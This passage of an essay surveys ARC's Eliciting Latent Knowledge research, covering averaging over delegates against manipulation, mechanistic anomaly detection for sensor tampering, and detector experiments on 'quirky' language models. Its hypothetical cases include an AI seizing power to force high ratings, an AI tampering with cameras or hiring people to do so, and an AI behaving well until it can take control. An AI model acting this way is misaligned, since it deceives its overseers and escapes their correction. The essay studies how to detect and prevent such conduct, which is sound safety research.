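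The average also has to cover the right alternatives. When the manipulator is an outsider, the AI must consider what the outsider might have done differently, which is harder than comparing its own options. It may know that a skilled adversary exists but be unable to work out any of the adversary's plans. Christiano and colleagues hope that the abstract reasoning an AI uses to predict such an adversary's effects will also let it estimate the alternatives, but they call this "far from certain". They think counterfactuals could remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

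Christiano gave an example of the difficulty in a reply to Dai under *ARC's first technical report*. If two AIs are both trying to manipulate someone in the same direction, the second can succeed if the first fails. Varying the first AI's choice then makes no difference, and in the example above all 1,000 selves would favour paperclips. Christiano hoped to vary every AI's decisions at once, but it was unclear whether this would be realistic.

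### When the unusual self is right

Averaging makes an unusual conclusion look suspect even when it is sound. Christiano and colleagues describe people who can breathe many different atmospheres without immediate harm but slowly lose their minds in most of them. If 950 of 1,000 possible atmospheres had this effect (again an invented number), the average would mostly reflect the judgments of the deranged selves, and the sane ones would look like victims of manipulation.

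They would therefore let certain arguments override the average, such as the argument that one situation most resembles the conditions humans are adapted to. A situation would not qualify just because it would have happened without the AI's involvement, since other manipulators may have arranged it. The AI can guard against strange air that damages the mind by keeping conditions familiar and changing them slowly, even if it doesn't understand why the damage occurs. Because the atmosphere is not an adversary, fairly simple caution may be enough. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a general problem of rapid technological change rather than a fault in alignment.

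Dai's objection is harder to answer. In the same comments, Dai asked why averaging wouldn't also filter out good arguments, such as a friend's. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible conversations contains the argument that would change someone's mind about eating meat. The self who heard it would be as unusual as the self who saw the paperclip advertisement, so averaging would filter out both their views.

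Christiano agreed that the method would remove any influence that significantly changes a person's values unless the person specifically wants it. The method would allow food because people want to eat food and not a random arrangement of atoms. A person may also choose which arguments to hear. But if they cannot tell whether the friend is helping or manipulating them, Christiano wrote, "you're on your own", and nothing in the proposal will lead the AI to clarify the difference. People could think separately until they were wise enough to recognise whom to trust, talk only to those they already trust, or commit early to avoiding powerful AI advisers. Dai had thought the proposal was more ambitious, but he accepted the answer and suggested saying clearly that the proposal does not let helpful arguments through.

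This concession weakens the premise that people can leave hard questions to wiser future selves. People often grow wiser through arguments they would not have known to ask for. A filter strong enough to stop the marketer limits that growth to influences people approve in advance, and these are hard to list because even ordinary social life mixes honest persuasion with competition for status. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending against persuasion by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. If so, people cannot leave all the hard questions for later, because they would need to answer one of the hardest to protect themselves in the meantime.

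### From a verdict to a trained AI

The delegates' verdicts are meant to form one part of a larger plan for outer alignment, the task of finding a training signal that we would be content for an AI to maximize. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the plan with an AI called Cakey, which is scored from 1 to 10 on how delicious its cakes are. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever.

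To avoid this, designers would try to obtain Cakey's knowledge without training Cakey. They would search for instructions that let a person with AI helpers bake equally good cakes. The best instructions might be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation", so ELK would translate the simulation's contents into facts that people care about, such as whether anyone is alive. The assisted person would then score predicted futures by whether they keep people safe and preserve options, deferring to later delegates. The designers would train a reward model on those scores and use it to train a new AI. Christiano and colleagues think ELK contains much of the difficulty of the whole plan. They expect the scoring to need only mundane facts, so the narrowest version of ELK might be enough.

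Some alignment researchers have read narrow ELK as a stopgap that keeps people safe until someone solves alignment another way. One of them contrasted it with extracting a predictor's whole understanding of human values and using that as an AI's goal, which would require eliciting something very complex with very vague boundaries. On this reading, the delegation scheme is a speculative attempt to turn the stopgap into a full goal, "pretty crazy but not obviously impossible". The stopgap requires fewer assumptions, since people can use honest answers about tampering without any theory of what their distant successors will want. But it gives the AI no long-term goal, so people would still need another way to decide what it should do.

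Another researcher replied that even a perfect goal would not be enough, because an AI trained on a reward may not pursue it. In the video game CoinRun, an AI rewarded only for reaching a coin learned to run to the end of the level, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Continued training can correct such errors if there is time, but not if the AI behaves well until it is able to take control, because a reward based on outcomes would not reveal the problem before then. The first researcher accepted this and limited the claim to outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal to train on.

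Christiano and colleagues make the same distinction and hope that progress on ELK will help with the remaining problem. Both problems require a training method that favours an honest system over a dishonest one with the same score.

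## Can a model's normal reasons be told from substitutes?

In the appendix on narrow elicitation, ARC used the idea of a normal cause to decide what counts as a failure. Within a year, that idea had become ARC's main hope for a solution. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in November 2022, Christiano describes joint work with Xu on a way to run the causal-history test automatically. They would explain why a model predicts an undisturbed diamond in cases people trust, then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. In the forum comments, Christiano noted how close this was to the appendix. ARC had tried simpler methods that avoided the philosophical problem, had given up on them, and was now trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason.

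### The same picture by another route

ARC states the problem using a function f, which runs the model on an input x and turns one property of the output into a number. For the vault, f(x) could be 1 if the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe and 0 otherwise. The training set D contains situations in which nobody fools the cameras. Across D, f(x) varies around an average, written E[f]. For a new input x\*, the task is to find how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones.

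Suppose the diamond appears safe in 80% of the situations in D and a thief visibly takes it in the rest, so E[f] is 0.8. On a night without a robbery, f(x\*) is 1 and the deviation is 0.2. On another night, a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, and both values are the same as before. We can therefore tell the two nights apart only by how the model arrived at those values.

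On D, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes, so each frame looks like the one before. On the night of the swap, the arrangement changed, and the frames match because the robber studied the diamond and made an object that reflects light the same way. The old mechanism therefore accounts for none of the 0.2. ARC argues that even a replica correct to the last atom would fail the test. An ordinary diamond's atoms stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that someone engineered to leave the arrangement as it was. Christiano thinks that if a robber's action left the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we could plausibly define that action as "not stealing the diamond".

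The detector needed here should flag any input that the model handles in a new way, even a familiar one, and pass the rest, however strange they are. An ordinary outlier detector looks for strange inputs instead.

### Deciding which mechanisms to trust

A large network's prediction is unlikely to have a single simple explanation. Thousands of mechanisms may contribute to it, and tampering may have some small weight among them even if D contains no examples of tampering. Nobody can go through all the mechanisms and label the bad ones.

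ARC proposes using a single number, ε, set higher than the share of the effect on D that bad mechanisms could account for. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the effect might be the full set of good ones. Given a new input, the algorithm searches these sets for the one that explains the new prediction least well. If that set fails to explain it, the overseers treat the prediction as suspect.

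Suppose stable atoms account for 99.5% of the effect on D, tampering accounts for 0.5%, and ε is 1%. Stable atoms alone pass the 99% threshold but explain nothing on a night of tampering, so the algorithm raises an alarm. On a night without tampering it raises no alarm, because every set that passes the threshold includes stable atoms.

The rule will sometimes flag ordinary events. If a billion equally important mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, a set can leave out any one of them, and the rule will flag an input that depends on the missing one. ARC considers such errors mild and would reduce ε to avoid them.

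### The missing pieces

This algorithm needs an explanation as input, and ARC did not have a satisfactory definition of one. Mathematical proof is too strict, since nobody expects to prove that a detailed simulation of physics keeps diamonds in place. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, an estimate that follows the model's workings and treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. ARC also thought that causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety group Redwood Research, might work.

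Even with a definition, researchers would still need a way to find explanations automatically in a network that nobody designed by hand. ARC called this step "quite difficult" and thought there was a good chance it would be impossible.

The overseers must also be able to check quickly which mechanism is at work. Christiano's example in the forum comments is an old test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then xⁿ and x leave the same remainder on division by n, for every whole number x. A few numbers that aren't prime, such as 561, pass as well, by a kind of coincidence. Mathematicians have fast ways to tell the two cases apart. Christiano knew of no example with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no efficient way to distinguish them, but could not say why this should always be so. ARC returned to the question in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

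Ramana Kumar doubted that the normal explanation would be about diamonds. It would describe circuits in the predictor that might only resemble a belief that objects persist, and these could work as usual on some new input even though the diamond was gone. Christiano replied that the algorithm needs only one explanation that covers D and fails on the new input, and asked what would be happening in the vault in Kumar's case. Christiano could not construct an example and suspected that none exists. Kumar also complained that the approach was unfalsifiable, because a counterexample needs two conflicting conditions: the predictor knows the diamond is unsafe, and its usual reasons for showing a safe one still apply. The approach does seem unfalsifiable for now, because no one has said exactly what an explanation is.

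### Good outcomes with unusual causes

A useful AI will sometimes have to do something new. If D contains no robberies, a clever defence against a robber is a new reason for the diamond to stay in place, and the test may flag it along with the tampering. The forum user Vaniver thought this would be typical. No drug can cure a previously incurable cancer "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano answered that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason but can be healthy for a new one.

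That is the right demand, and it matches the appendix, where what matters is the link between people and the picture of them. But it is hard to specify to the algorithm which link has to be normal. ARC concedes that this can't be done with a single sensor. Suppose there is both a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On D, both readings look right because the diamond is safe. A new defence would still make them look right by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a robber could do so by tampering with both sensors. The algorithm could therefore check whether the readings still agree because of the cause they shared on D. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

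David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, did not think the problem would go away. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots. The vault's AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi doubted that any boundary would put this defence on the normal side and tampering on the anomalous side. Colleagues at ARC agreed that outlandish cases would set off false alarms. Matolcsi expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, but admitted that the disagreement might be meaningless, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

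ARC's answer relied on the fact that half-finished tampering looks odd. If you delete half the steps of a plan that protects the diamond without tampering, a thief may get in through an unlocked door, but all the cameras will then show that the diamond is gone. If you delete half the steps of a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal. So if the predictor forecasts contradictory pictures when only part of a plan is carried out, the plan probably involves tampering.

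Matolcsi called the idea clever and raised four objections:

- ARC had no method for doing this and no clear reason to think heuristic arguments would help. Researchers can already delete parts of an input, or add noise to a model's internal activity, without any theory of explanation.
- The number of partial plans doubles with every extra step. Matolcsi expected an efficient search to get round this.
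- The AI might hire people to do the tampering. Half of that plan probably leads to no tampering or to all of it, so the pictures stay consistent. ARC might instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will reach the second camera". But an honest plan's explanation includes facts like "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi had no idea what the cameras would show without that.
- The robber may be the one who tampers. An AI that protects every camera looks guilty under this test, because half of its plan leaves half the cameras exposed and the pictures disagree.

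ARC acknowledged the last point as a weakness and had no solution. Even a perfect implementation would have this problem, because it would reject the behaviour an owner most wants. The case of the hired tamperers is at least as damaging, since an AI capable enough to need this test could easily delegate the tampering.

Matolcsi also considered an easier version of the task, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the detector only has to notice quickly when a faster model would give a different one. This makes it clear what counts as an anomaly, but the task may still be hopeless in the worst case. For example, a strong chess program often picks the same move as an exhaustive search through every possible game, yet Matolcsi could not imagine matching the program's internal activity to parts of that search.

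Christiano had hoped that the test would also catch an AI that behaves well only until it can safely stop. Such an AI might decide on every input whether to tell the truth, and on D always decide to. A set of mechanisms could replace this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still explain everything on D. But it would not explain the first lie, so the algorithm would flag that lie. Matolcsi objected that the AI acts for the same reason in training and afterwards, because it always does whatever helps it gain power. Both descriptions fit the same AI, and which one the algorithm would use depends on how finely it divides up mechanisms, which ARC had not settled.

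### Tests on language models

ARC pointed out that existing models already pose hard anomaly-detection problems, though not hard instances of ELK, so experiments don't have to wait for the theory. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, which served as D. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with unfamiliar names.

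The score is the probability that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector trained only on trusted questions averaged 0.85 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79. Scores differed greatly between tasks, as these means across detectors show.

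| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned both ways of answering on the last two tasks, so there was a difference to detect. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

The detectors did about as well on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, which suggests that they were not just reacting to errors. But they may have been reacting partly to the names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single names Alice and Bob with larger groups, scores fell or failed to improve on every task except one.

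Most of these detectors measure how far a model's internal activity is from its activity on trusted questions, without explaining either. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC's Eric Neyman argued that some directions of internal activity affect behaviour much more than others, and that a simple distance may miss a telling combination of activations, such as the product of three. ARC therefore wants to find the features that cause good performance on D and look for outliers among those. The experiments show that the simpler distance-based method is unreliable, but they don't test ARC's method.

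A more direct approach is to search a model for its own distinction between true and false, using either no labels or only labels from easy tasks. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of such methods under less favourable conditions than earlier studies had used, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one test, the methods had to identify correct solutions to maths problems, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. This resembles the human simulator on a small scale, since the methods picked up what somebody believed instead of what was true.

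Unbalanced training data also hurt performance. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones. A method trained on a separate, easy set of labelled statements reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one. Safety work will often involve unbalanced data, because overseers have plenty of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. On maths problems, however, two of the label-free methods did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

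The remaining test concerns the word "unambiguous". Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give the maths extreme scores and the politics middling ones. Some methods ranked the maths well, at over 0.8, but all of them gave the political judgments about equally extreme scores. Narrow elicitation requires separating questions that have a definite answer from those that don't, and an overseer could not rely on these scores to do that. Combining methods helped only partly.

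Both studies tested fairly small models, now a few generations old, on questions whose answers the researchers knew. Such tests can expose a weak method, but passing them would not establish that a method works when nobody can check the answers.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl and colleagues proved that training may produce an agent that tells the evaluator what the evaluator would believe, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. In their proof, an agent that aims to give true answers and one that aims to give answers the evaluator accepts behave the same way in every training situation. A training strategy based only on that behaviour can't distinguish the two goals, so it may instil either.

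The theorem rules out only a guarantee, but more data of the same kind cannot remove the ambiguity. Adding situations where the evaluator makes learnable mistakes would not help either, because an agent that reproduced those mistakes would then earn more reward.

The theorem need not apply to methods that read a model's internals, but that isn't evidence that these methods work. Friedl and colleagues list feedback from interpretability tools, which try to make a model's internal workings readable, as future work. Such a method would have to recognise the honest agent from its workings, which would require something like the explanations ARC has been unable to define.

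The formal setting is also simpler than ELK in two ways. The agent and the developers share the same variables, so no one has to translate between different pictures of the world. Questions are also limited to the values of variables, such as whether the sun is shining, and don't cover the causal structure behind them. "Does the camera show a diamond for the normal reason?" is a causal question, so the theorem doesn't cover it as it stands. It would cover a substitute such as "Has anyone replaced the camera feed?" if the feed is one of the shared variables.

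### The 2021 forecast and ARC's position in 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what makes it difficult. By then they had settled on one approach and could name the steps it lacked. This was progress in choosing a direction, but they still lacked the definition that was the approach's central step. Christiano gave even odds that a worst-case solution exists. That question is still open, since nobody has produced one and the impossibility theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model.

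Four years later, the definition is still missing. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an "optional" ingredient of the plan. It reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. ARC now concentrates on estimating a network's average behavior from its weights, without running it on samples. The researcher still thinks the test could help distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody hacked the cameras.

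ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes and to take only facts about the outside data as given, according to a 2026 reply from ARC to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In that post, Matolcsi had worried that if some facts about a model could go unexplained, "the model behaves nicely when asked" might become one of them. The new aim closes this loophole but makes the task harder. Another ARC researcher, replying to the same post, had counted false alarms in anomaly detection among the objections that worried them most.

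Christiano has since returned to lead ARC, and *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes its plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier 50%, which concerned whether a solution exists at all, and those goals don't include a working anomaly detector. Christiano still believes that explanations would let developers train an AI on the causes of what they observe, but ARC has spent little time on that recently because it expects finding explanations to be the harder part.
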